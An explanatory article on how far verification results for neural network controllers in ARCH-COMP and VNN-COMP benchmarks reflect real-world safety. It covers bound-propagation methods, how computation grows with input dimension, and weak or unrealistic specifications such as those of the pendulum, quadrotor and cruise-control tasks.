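# How well benchmark results for verified neural controllers reflect real safety

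## What it means to call a neural controller verified

A neural controller is a neural network that controls a physical system such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. Many times a second, it takes in measurements of the system and outputs a command, such as how hard a motor should turn. These controllers have performed impressively on hard robotics problems. But Dawson, Gao and Fan note in their survey of the field, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), that they are less transparent than older designs and come with no guarantee of safety or stability.

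Formal verification tries to supply a guarantee by proving a mathematical statement about every situation in some range, rather than running the controller on a sample of situations. Software does most of the proving, and researchers compare their programs on shared problems. They do this at ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" whose category for neural controllers reached its eighth edition in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's twelve problems. The smallest, a pendulum, is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

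### A pendulum and a small network

A ball sits at the end of a massless beam, and a motor at the other end turns the beam to stop the ball from falling over. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. In a proof, equations of motion stand in for it. Here there is one:

θ″ = (g/L) sin θ + (u − cθ′) / (mL²)

θ is the angle from upright, θ′ the angular velocity, θ″ the angular acceleration and u the motor's torque. The constants are gravity g, the beam's length L, the ball's mass m and the friction c. With the competition's values (m = L = 0.5, c = 0, g = 1) the equation reduces to θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8u. The first term is gravity pulling the ball over, the second is the motor. Angle and angular velocity together describe this plant completely at any moment, so its state dimension is 2. The quadrotor in the same competition has state dimension 12.

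The controller is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 25 neurons each, and one output. Its makers trained it by behaviour cloning, fitting it to examples of another controller's behaviour. Every 0.05 seconds it takes the current angle and velocity and outputs a torque, which the motor holds until the next reading. The torque changes the angle, and the new angle goes back into the network. Together, the controller and plant form the closed loop.

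Many verification tools examine the network alone, or "open loop". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the usual form of the question: for every input that satisfies a condition P, does the output satisfy a condition Q? For the pendulum, one could ask whether the torque always points back towards upright when the ball leans by more than half a radian. Even if it does, the ball may not come back, because that also depends on how strong the torque is, how fast the ball is already moving, and what the network outputs at every later step.

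A closed-loop specification is the formal statement that someone wants to prove about the controlled system's behavior, including the starting states and the time span. In the 2026 competition, the pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright (57 to 67 degrees), with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. Its angle must lie between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start. An instance consists of one network, one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances.

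A verifier can return three verdicts on an instance. "Verified" means it has proved the specification. "Falsified" means it has found a counterexample, in this case a permitted starting state from which the angle is outside the limits at some moment when it should be inside. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time. Three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, verified the pendulum in 2026, each in under five seconds. JuliaReach returned "unknown" on the quadrotor because its calculation was too imprecise to prove the controller correct, although simulations suggested that it was. A verifier is sound if it never calls a false specification verified, however often it returns "unknown", and complete if it would decide every instance given enough time.

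### The form of the claim, and who fills it in

Nearly every safety claim of this sort has the same shape:

The model's trajectory stays out of the unsafe set U for all starting states in X₀, all disturbances in W and all times t from 0 to T.

Some specifications also require the system to reach a goal. The word "all" is what makes the claim strong, and testing can't establish it. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) showed this in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, using a different pendulum from the OpenAI Gym collection of training tasks. A controller in that task loses points at each step for leaning and for moving, so a perfect score is zero. One of their controllers, a short formula fitted to a trained network, averaged −207 over 100 test episodes. The network itself averaged −149, so the formula was worse, but not alarmingly so. They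 then proved that, in the same simulator they had used to tune it, the formula has a periodic orbit, a motion that repeats forever without the pendulum settling upright. They found no stable orbit of that kind for the large network, but they did find trajectories that scored far below its average.

The universal claim is useful, but what it guarantees depends on X₀, W, T, U and the model, all of which the benchmark's author chooses.

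A small change to X₀, the set of starting states, can change the verdict. In the competition's report for 2022, Manzanas Lopez (2022) gave the pendulum a starting angle of up to 1.2 radians instead of 1.175, a difference of 1.4 degrees, and the controller violated the specification. *Inverted Pendulum*, a page of JuliaReach's documentation with runnable code, shows both versions for the same network. With starting angles up to 1.175 radians, the verdict is "verified". With the larger set, the verdict is "falsified", because from its far corner, at 1.2 radians, the pendulum is still leaning by more than 1 radian after half a second.

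The smaller start set was in place by 2024. In that year's report, Manzanas Lopez wrote that existing benchmarks had been changed to make them more challenging. The new version is harder for the tools, because it requires a proof over the whole start set, whereas a single bad trajectory was enough to settle the old one. But it is easier for the controller. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) still uses the old version, starting the competition's pendulum at up to 1.2 radians. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) has an inverted pendulum that starts within 0.35 of upright and must stay within 0.5, in both angle and velocity. A controller described as "verified on the inverted pendulum" could have been verified on any of these versions.

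For the competition's pendulum, the set of disturbances W contains only zero, so the model includes no gusts or knocks to the ball. The competition's unicycle problem, a simple model of a car, does include a disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. JuliaReach's analysis treats this error as a constant of unknown value, so it doesn't cover an error that varies during the run.

T is 1 second, or twenty outputs of the network, and the specification doesn't cover what happens afterwards. U is also odd, because a pendulum that hangs at 50 degrees from upright throughout the last half-second satisfies the specification, while one that swings up and overshoots the vertical by a single degree in that period violates it. The specification is a reasonable test problem for software, but satisfying it doesn't mean that the controller balances the pendulum.

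The choice of model alone can also reverse the verdict. In the 2026 competition, three tools verified the pendulum and the fourth, immrax, falsified it on the same start set. The same split had appeared in 2025, and Manzanas Lopez explained in that year's report that immrax uses a different closed loop. In immrax's model, the torque responds continuously to the ball's movement, whereas the other tools hold each torque for 0.05 seconds. Both verdicts can be correct because they apply to different mathematical models.

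### Three kinds of evidence

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states forward in time to find every state the closed loop can enter. A tool can rarely compute this reachable set exactly, so it computes a larger set that encloses it. For the pendulum, the tool takes the box of starting states, bounds the torques that the network could output anywhere in the box, and applies the equation of motion to the box for 0.05 seconds under all of those torques. It then encloses the result in a new, simple shape and repeats until time T. If none of the enclosures touches the unsafe set, the tool has proved that no trajectory of the model does so up to time T. However, a loose enclosure can overlap the unsafe set even when the exact system meets its specification, and then the attempt fails (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with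 Neural Network Controllers*). Splitting the start set helps, and JuliaReach cut the pendulum's into twelve boxes.

The second family looks for a certificate, a function of the state whose properties imply safety or stability if they hold everywhere in a region. A Lyapunov function certifies stability by decreasing along every trajectory, like energy, until the system comes to rest at its goal. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system is proved to return to the goal. A barrier function certifies safety by separating the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. People used to construct these functions by hand. Now they often train a second neural network to be the certificate, but it is only a candidate until someone checks that the required properties hold. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025)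 describes a rigorous procedure that alternates between training the network on sampled states and using a logic solver to check the properties across the model's states. If the check succeeds, the result is a proof. It is stronger in one respect than a proof that holds only up to a final time T, because the definition of safety that Dawson and colleagues use has no time limit.

Safe reinforcement learning (RL) measures a controller's safety instead of proving it. In RL, the controller, or policy, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Safe RL adds a constraint, typically a cost budget, which limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour per episode. Researchers run the trained policy for a set of test episodes and report its average reward and average cost. These averages prove nothing about any particular starting state. They are also imprecise. A policy with no violations in 100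 independent episodes could still have a violation rate of nearly 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence.

The families differ more in their evidence than in how the controllers are trained. A team can train a controller by RL and then try to prove something about it, as the competition does with its spacecraft-docking problem. Some results fall between the families. GoTube, a tool in the 2024 competition, returned "verified" based on a statistical argument with 90 percent confidence, and Manzanas Lopez warned that comparing it with the sound tools might not be fair.

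### What has to hold before "verified" implies "safe"

A tool's "verified" result supports the conclusion that a machine is safe only if five conditions all hold. If one fails, the machine may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so. The first condition is a matter of mathematics and software, while the other four depend on facts about the world that no verifier can check from the benchmark files. Later sections test these conditions against the evidence.

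1. The verdict is correct. The tool must be free of bugs that matter, and the network it analyses must be the network that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers work on a translated copy of the network, and that they may reason about exact real numbers where the trained network uses floating-point numbers, which round.

2. The specification captures the danger. For the pendulum it plainly doesn't, if the danger is that the ball eventually falls. There is a general difficulty behind this. People understand a danger in terms of the physical problem, while a verifier works on vectors of numbers, and somebody has to translate. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

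3. The model matches the machine. *OVERT* (2021), which uses a similar pendulum, lists the usual simplifications: all the mass at one point, a rod that weighs nothing, no air resistance. The competition's version also drops friction, puts no limit on the torque and sets gravity to 1, about a tenth of its real value if the units are metres and seconds. Small mismatches can matter. When Cyranka and colleagues swapped one standard rule for simulating motion for another, leaving the time step alone, the average score of a ten-neuron network dropped from −157 to −304. The large network's hardly moved (−149 to −138), so the sensitivity varies a lot from one controller to the next.

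4. The sensors report the true state. The pendulum's network receives the exact angle and velocity at every step. A real one would receive a sensor reading, with noise and delay. Dawson and colleagues likewise set out the theory for a fully observed state and treat imperfect measurement as a separate problem.

5. Use stays inside X₀ and W. The proof for the pendulum covers starts up to 1.175 radians with nothing disturbing the ball. At 1.2 radians the same controller fails its specification, so an operator whose angle sensor is off by 1.5 degrees couldn't tell whether the proof applies.

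## How verifiers reach a verdict, and why dimension makes it expensive

A verifier computes limits that hold for a whole box of inputs at once, because the pendulum has infinitely many starting states and no program can try them all. It then checks whether those limits are tight enough to prove the specification. If they aren't, it cuts the box into smaller boxes and tries again. When a proof takes a lot of computation, the number of cuts is usually the reason.

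Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, put the task in a standard form, which is to show that a function F(x) is greater than 0 for every input x in a given box. F can be a network alone, or a network joined to the plant's equations and a certificate, as long as it consists of simple operations such as sums, products, sines and ReLUs. The ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, computes max(0, x). Without its ReLUs, a ReLU network would be one linear function, and a verifier could find its minimum over a box from the signs of the coefficients.

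### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's outputs, layer by layer. The simplest version tracks one interval per neuron. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, −x lies between −1 and 1, and the computed limits on their sum, ReLU(x) − x, are −1 and 2. These limits are valid but loose. ReLU(x) − x equals 0 when x is positive and −x otherwise, so its actual range is 0 to 1. The interval calculation does not account for both terms containing the same x. It gets −1 by adding the lowest value of ReLU(x), which requires x ≤ 0, to the lowest value of −x, which requires x = 1.

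Linear bound propagation keeps the connection between the terms. CROWN, the method behind several leading tools, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The lines depend on the range [l, u] of the number entering the neuron:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is 0, and both lines are exact.
- If l ≥ 0, the output equals the input, and both lines are exact.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the two endpoints, so ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1, so ReLU(x) ≥ αx.

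A neuron is stable if its range doesn't straddle zero. Only unstable neurons introduce error.

To get a lower bound, CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with its lower line where the weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons, and CROWN repeats the substitution until only the inputs remain, which gives F(x) ≥ a·x + b. The minimum of a·x + b over the box is easy to compute, and if it is above zero, the proof is finished. The lines require l and u for every neuron, which the tool can get by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron.

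Plain CROWN picks the slope α by a fixed rule. α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can leave a true property unproved but can't produce a false proof. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is valid but too low to prove the specification, the tool splits the problem and bounds each piece again. This is branch and bound. It helps because a curve looks straighter over a shorter stretch, and because more neurons become stable in a smaller box. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines these methods, usually handles control problems in this order:

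1. Search for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points. If one turns up, the verdict is "falsified".
2. Bound the whole box once. If the bound is above zero, the verdict is "verified".
3. Otherwise cut the box in two, bound both halves, discard any half that passes, and cut the rest again.

The tool can cut the longest side of a box, but it often does better to cut the side with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), because that input moves the linear bound most. It can instead split on a neuron, with one branch assuming that the neuron's input is positive and the other that it is negative. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. If any box is still undecided at the time limit, the verdict is "unknown".

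A small example shows how much the number of boxes depends on the bounds. Take n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let

y = Σ (ReLU(xᵢ) − xᵢ), summed over all n inputs.

The specification is y ≥ −0.1n. It holds with room to spare, since y is never negative.

Plain intervals on the whole box give only y ≥ −n. On a smaller box inside [0, 1]ⁿ with sides of width w, each term is bounded below by −w, and the total by −nw. That is enough only if w is at most 0.1, so each axis needs 10 pieces. (The piece nearest zero can extend down to −1, because negative inputs don't loosen the bound here.) The proof therefore takes 10ⁿ boxes, which is 100 for n = 2 and 10¹² for n = 12. At a million boxes a second, the latter would take over 11 days. Using long, thin boxes doesn't reduce the number needed. Within [0, 1]ⁿ, the sides of any box that passes average at most 0.1, so its volume there is at most 0.1ⁿ,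 and filling the space takes at least 10ⁿ boxes.

The linear bound ReLU(x) ≥ x, which is the lower line with α = 1, proves the specification without any splits, whether n is 2 or 12, because it gives y ≥ Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ) = 0. α-CROWN's search leads to this slope because the bound for a general α is −(1 − α)n, which improves steadily as α rises to 1.

The example favors linear bounds. Suppose a second neuron, also computing ReLU(xᵢ), replaces the plain xᵢ in each term. Now y is zero everywhere, but CROWN bounds the two neurons with separate lines, and the best it can prove on the whole box is y ≥ −0.5n. Splitting every axis at zero makes all the neurons stable and the bound exact, but it produces 2ⁿ boxes, or 4,096 for n = 12. That number is manageable, though it doubles with each added input.

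The number of boxes also depends on how much slack the specification leaves. In the original example, proving y ≥ −0.01n with intervals would take 100ⁿ boxes, and no number of boxes would prove y ≥ 0, although it is true.

So dimension is the exponent, and the quality of the bounds determines the base, which was 10 for intervals and 1 for linear bounds in the original example.

A network can become harder to verify even when its function, specification and input dimension stay the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest for tools that mostly check networks open loop. One of its benchmarks comes from ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. The two best tools solved all 120 instances,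 a mix of original and rewritten networks, while another tool, Bright, solved 82.

### What the closed loop adds

These methods bound a controller's output for a single reading of the state. Reachability analysis needs such a bound at every control step, and each step starts from the enclosure the previous one produced. That enclosure is a little too large, so it contains some states the system can't reach, and the tool has to enclose everything that would follow from those as well.

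The error can grow very fast. Take a plant whose state is a single number x and whose next state is x + u, where u is the controller's output. If the controller sets u = −0.5x, the state halves at every step. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. A tool that bounds u separately gets a range of −0.5 to 0.5, and adding this to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. The computed range therefore grows by half at each step, although the true range halves. After 20 steps, the length of the pendulum's run, the computed range extends to about ±3,300, while the true state is within a millionth of zero. As with the interval bound on ReLU(x) − x, the error arises because the calculation treats two quantities as independent when one determines the other.

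Now suppose the tool bounds u by linear functions of x, with an error of at most e per step. The next state is then within e of 0.5x. Each step halves the errors from earlier steps, so the accumulated error never exceeds 2e. If each step instead increased earlier errors by 10 percent, the accumulated error could reach about 57e after 20 steps. A strongly stabilising controller is therefore easier to verify, provided the tool tracks how u depends on x.

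With several state variables, the shape of the enclosure can also make the tool overestimate the set of reachable states. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box √2 times as wide to hold it. If the tool drew a new box around the previous one at each step, a system that only rotated its states by 45 degrees per step would appear to spread to 1,024 times its original width in 20 steps. In n dimensions, a rotation can widen the box by a factor of up to √n per step, which is about 3.5 for 12 state variables.

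Tools for closed loops avoid plain boxes for these reasons, and Sasaki and colleagues describe what the entrants in the 2026 control competition use instead. CROWN-Reach follows the plant with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus a small error interval, and combines them symbolically with CROWN's linear bounds on the network. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it passes sets through the network as zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes built by adding line segments. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a generalisation that can have curved sides.

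Splitting the starting set tightens the enclosures, but the tool then has to follow every piece through all the steps. Ten pieces per axis would again mean 10¹² pieces for a 12-dimensional plant. The competition's starting sets are narrow, which helps. In the unicycle problem, each of the four state variables starts in an interval at most 0.05 wide, and the tools follow that set for 50 control steps.

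Certificates avoid the accumulation because a Lyapunov function only has to decrease from one step to the next, so the tool bounds a single step. But the bound has to hold throughout the region that the certificate covers, which is normally much larger than a competition's starting set.

### What the worst case implies

No verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. More precisely, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. It is in NP because running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, and it is complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve all instances in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

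Verification is hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network evaluates the conditions, and the other half rules out inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

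A newer result ties the difficulty to the input dimension. A ReLU network cuts its input space into regions and is linear within each one. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions is at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d), and a tool could settle the question by checking them all. For the pendulum's controller, that figure is 25⁴, or about 390,000. With 12 inputs instead of 2, it would be 25²⁴, or more than 10³³. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case no method does essentially better than this enumeration, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The paper also shows that the problem remains NP-hard with a single input if the number of layers can grow, so low dimension doesn't guarantee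 easy verification.

These theorems are about the hardest networks of a given size, which researchers construct specifically for the proofs. Froese and colleagues build theirs from the problem of finding groups of mutually connected points in a graph. There is no particular reason to expect a controller trained to balance a pendulum to resemble such a network. So NP-completeness doesn't imply that a particular 12-dimensional controller is impractical to verify.

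ACAS Xu is an old benchmark of 45 networks that give aircraft turning advice from five inputs. Tools originally took from seconds to days per instance, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The problem was still NP-complete, but the tools and hardware had improved. Four tools also solved all 100 of the 3-SAT networks, which have up to 100 variables and hence up to 10³⁰ combinations of values, though random 3-SAT puzzles of this size are easy for ordinary logic solvers too.

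Still, proofs were harder to find than counterexamples. Two tools, NNV and n2v, found counterexamples for all 50 solvable puzzles but couldn't prove that any of the 50 unsolvable ones was unsolvable.

Good results on existing benchmarks don't show that the computation will stay manageable as dimension rises. With five inputs, a method that needs ten pieces per axis has only 10⁵ boxes to check, so the exponential growth can go unnoticed.

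### Which kind of size matters

The total computation is roughly the amount needed to bound one box multiplied by the number of boxes. Parameter count, the usual measure of a network's size, mainly affects the computation per box.

VGGNet16, an image classifier used in VNN-COMP, has 138 million parameters, while the pendulum's controller has about 750. Yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGGNet16 instances in 2026, and the next three tools proved 16, 15 and 15. They could do this because each instance starts from one image and lets only some of its 150,528 input values vary, in some cases just a single pixel. When so little changes, nearly every neuron can stay on the same side of zero. The network is then almost linear on that set of inputs, and one pass of linear bounds may be enough. Three instances took α,β-CROWN about 18 minutes each, while nearly all the others took between 9 and 27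 seconds. The slow ones may be those in which many pixels vary, though Ladner and colleagues don't break the times down that way.

The MetaRoom benchmark is similar. Its networks recognise objects in a room from images of 5,376 numbers, and the verifier checks whether the answer changes when the camera shifts by only about 0.01 millimetres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 instances.

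Control problems tend to combine a small network with a large set of inputs. The cersyve benchmark tests whether safety certificates for simple control tasks hold throughout a bounded state space. Ladner and colleagues point out that most other benchmarks cover only small disturbances around data samples, or only part of the space.

| Problem | Network | Input dimension | Set of inputs | Best result in 2026 |
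|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters | 150,528 | One image, with 1 to 150,528 values varying | 18 of 18 |
| MetaRoom | 4 or 6 convolutional layers | 5,376 | Camera shifts of about 0.01 mm or turns of about 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
| cersyve | Certificate, controller and plant combined | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Competition pendulum | About 750 parameters | 2 | A rectangle of 0.175 by 0.2, followed for 20 steps | Verified |

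The best tools handled all four benchmarks, so it is more informative to compare a weaker tool's results across different problems. n2v proved 91 of the 93 MetaRoom instances that other tools proved, but none of cersyve's six. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 instances, but none of the 68 instances that the leaders proved on a benchmark about the stability of a controller for a drone that flies in a vertical plane. These comparisons are rough, since time limits differ between benchmarks and a tool may handle some operations badly for reasons unrelated to scale. But the results are hard to explain if parameter count is what makes verification difficult.

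Input dimension can be misleading in the same way, because the number of boxes produced by splitting depends on how many directions the input set extends in. The VGGNet16 network always has 150,528 inputs, but if only one of them varies, the set is a line segment, and cutting it into ten pieces gives ten boxes.

The width of the set doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify either, because training can make a network easier to bound. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks of the same design that classify small photographs, each trained to resist changes of a different size. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. It ran out of time on 6.6 percent of them for the network with the smaller changes, but only 1.3 percent for the network whose changes were four times as large. Part of the gap exists because the second network misclassifies more images, and those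 need no proof. Among correctly classified images, the rates are about 7.9 and 2.3 percent. The second network is easier to verify but less accurate, classifying 57 percent of images correctly against 84 percent for the first.

Verifying one small set takes little computation, but a moving robot needs many of them. A MetaRoom set that allows a shift of 0.01 millimetres in either direction covers 0.02 millimetres of travel, so covering one centimetre along one axis takes 500 sets. If sets could have the same width along the other two axes, covering a cube one centimetre on each side would take 125 million, for a single camera orientation.

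## What the closed-loop reachability competition proves

ARCH-COMP's category for neural controllers tests how well verifiers can follow a set of states through many control steps. Four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Their developers ran them on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues call the networks "fairly simple", since none has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. No plant has more than 12 state variables.

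Several benchmarks have more than one controller or scenario, for 23 instances in all. In the table, V means verified, F falsified and U unknown, and a dash means the developers reported no result. The third column gives the width of the starting interval for the variables that vary.

| Task | State variables | Starting set | Time span (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
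| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Positions 20 and 1, speeds 0.2 | 5 s (50) | V | V | V | V |
| TORA (cart with a rotating arm), stay in a box | 4 | 0.1 each | 20 s (20) | V | V | – | V |
| TORA, reach a target, two controllers | 4 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 5 s (10) | V | V | V | V |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 10 s (50) | V | V | – | V |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance), eight scenarios | 3, plus the last advice given | Altitude 4 ft | 10 s (10) | 3 V, 5 F | 3 V, 5 F | – | 2 V, 2 F |
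| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.175 and 0.2 | 1 s (20) | V | V | F | V |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | 0.3 each | 1 s (20) | U | V | – | V |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | 0.3 each | 0.4 s (20) | F | F | – | F |
| Airplane | 12 | Six at 1.0, six fixed | 2 s (20) | F | F | – | F |
| Attitude control | 6 | 0.01 each | 3 s (30) | V | V | unclear | V |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Six at 0.8, six fixed | 5 s (50) | V | V | – | U |
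| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Positions 36, velocities 0.56 | 40 s (40) | U | – | – | U |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | Two at 0.2, two fixed | 6 s (30) | V | V | – | U |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | Two at 0.2, two fixed | 6 s (30) | V | V | V | V |
| CartPole (pole on a moving cart) | 4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 10 s (500) | V, smaller set | U | – | – |

Together, the tools decided 21 of the 23 instances on the full starting set, verifying 14 and falsifying seven. The two largest plants, the airplane and the quadrotor, have 12 state variables each, and the next largest have six. The airplane's controller fails its specification, so the quadrotor is the only 12-dimensional plant whose controller the tools proved to meet its specification.

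### The quadrotor

The quadrotor's state variables are its three position coordinates, its three velocity components, its roll, pitch and yaw angles, and its turning rates. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and sets the thrust and the roll and pitch torques ten times a second. Each position coordinate and velocity component can start anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, while the angles and turning rates start at exactly zero. The altitude has to settle between 0.94 and 1.06, over a time span of 5 seconds. Gravity is set to 9.81, so the units are presumably metres and seconds.

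The specification sets no deadline for entering that band. On the weakest reading, it requires only that the altitude be within 6 centimetres of one metre at the end of the 5 seconds, for every permitted starting state. It doesn't limit sideways drift, speed or tilt. The model has no wind or sensor noise, and its equations don't cap the thrust.

The number 12 also overstates the size of the problem. The starting set extends in only six directions, so cutting every axis into ten pieces would give a million boxes rather than 10¹². One variable never changes at all. The yaw rate r obeys

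r′ = ((Jx − Jy) p q + τ) / Jz

where p and q are the roll and pitch rates, the J's measure the quadrotor's resistance to turning about each axis, and τ is the yaw torque. The model sets Jx = Jy and τ = 0, so r stays at zero throughout. The other angles and rates can leave zero once the controller acts, and the tools have to track them, so the task is still harder than one with a six-dimensional plant.

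A real quadrotor is never exactly level, and a tilt of a hundredth of a degree puts it outside X₀ at the start, so the proof doesn't apply. The proof also can't be repeated to cover later 5-second periods, because that would require the enclosure at 5 seconds to fit inside the starting set. The altitude ends near 1 but has to start at 0.4 or below. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, suggested looking for a set that stops growing as a way past finite time spans, and noted that none of the competing tools did so.

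The three tools that tried the quadrotor in 2026 got very different results. CORA proved the specification in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, eight along each of three axes and two along a fourth, and took 3,466 seconds even in parallel. JuliaReach could prove the specification only for starting states in [−0.004, 0.004]⁶, a box with 1 percent of the full set's width in each of six dimensions and therefore 10⁻¹² of its volume. At about 10 seconds per box, JuliaReach would need about 300,000 years to cover the full set one box at a time.

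The quality of the bounds probably explains much of the gap. In 2022, CORA could verify the quadrotor only by approximating the network's first nonlinear layer with quadratic polynomials, and it needed 3,943 seconds. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) confirm in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* that linear approximations of all the neurons weren't enough, and credit a method that refines the approximations automatically. With that method, the time fell to 358 seconds. By 2025 it was down to 30 seconds, according to Manzanas Lopez. The first drop also reflects a change of hardware, because the developers used their own machines in 2022, but every tool has run on the same server since 2023.

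These times don't include the human work. In 2023, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that developers still had to tune their tools' settings by hand, which takes time and expertise. CORA's developers tuned theirs for every benchmark again in 2026. A team with a new 12-dimensional controller would probably need more than 33 seconds to get an answer.

### Settings that change the answer

CORA verified CartPole only for a reduced starting set. Its developers cut the starting interval to 40 percent of its width in each of the four dimensions, so the proof covers 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent, of the set's volume. CROWN-Reach tried the full set and returned "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues think the frequent control steps are the cause. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to analyze 500 steps, and enclosure error can build up at each one. The only "verified" result for the full set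 was a statistical one from GoTube in 2024.

Developers haven't always reported results for reduced sets in the same way. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists JuliaReach's quadrotor result as a tick labelled "small X0". In 2026, the table has a question mark, and the result for the small set appears only in the text. Anyone counting ticks would conclude that JuliaReach had become worse at the quadrotor, although it proves the same thing as before.

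A different kind of setting lies behind immrax's results. Engineers call the competition's standard arrangement sample-and-hold, while immrax can only handle continuous feedback. If N is the network, x the state and Δ the time between readings, the two rules are:

- Sample-and-hold: u(t) = N(x(kΔ)) for all t from kΔ up to (k+1)Δ.
- Continuous feedback: u(t) = N(x(t)).

A one-variable plant shows how continuous feedback and sample-and-hold differ. The plant is x′ = u, the controller is u = −10x, and the sampling interval Δ is 0.05 seconds. Under continuous feedback, x shrinks to e^(−0.5), or 61 percent, of its value over each interval. Under sample-and-hold it shrinks to 50 percent, because the controller holds the input it computed at the start of the interval, when x was larger. If the gain is five times higher, so that u = −50x, continuous feedback shrinks x to 8 percent of its value over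 each interval, but sample-and-hold multiplies it by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so x alternates in sign and grows without limit. A digital controller with this gain and sampling interval would therefore fail, even though a stability proof for the continuous version would be correct.

The single pendulum shows the opposite discrepancy. The continuous version fails from the upper corner of the starting set, but the sample-and-hold version passes. The extra push from held commands may be the reason, but nobody has checked. Controllers on real machines usually run on digital processors that read sensors at intervals, so sample-and-hold is normally the more realistic model. immrax's fast times, such as 0.12 seconds for cruise control, are for a different mathematical problem from the one the other tools solved.

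immrax's result on attitude control is unusable as published. Sasaki and colleagues mark the task as falsified in immrax's table but write in the text that the tool verified it. In their closing discussion, they list attitude control as a task where continuous feedback changes the outcome, which fits the table. The task description adds to the confusion, because its stated aim is to show that the specification "does not hold", whereas the three other tools all verified it.

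### How much the specifications demand

One way to judge a specification is to check whether a controller that does nothing would satisfy it. A short calculation shows that such a controller would satisfy the specifications of two of the 12 benchmarks.

In the cruise-control task, a car travels at about 30 metres per second, at least 79 metres behind another car, which begins to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. For 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres. All four tools verified the network, but a controller that always requested zero acceleration would also meet this requirement. In the worst case, the rear car would travel about 150.5 metres in the 5 seconds and the braking car about 139, so the gap would still be over 67 metres. The rear car would first break the distance rule after just under 7 seconds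 and hit the car in front after about 10. The proof rules out some bad behaviour, such as speeding up into the braking car, but it isn't evidence that the network brakes in time.

In the attitude control benchmark, a rotating body such as a satellite must stay out of one small box of states for 3 seconds. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be its rates of rotation about the first two axes. With the control torques off, the equations of motion keep 6ω₁² + ω₂² constant. This quantity is at least 1.45 throughout the starting set and at most 0.49 in the unsafe box, so the uncontrolled body never enters the box.

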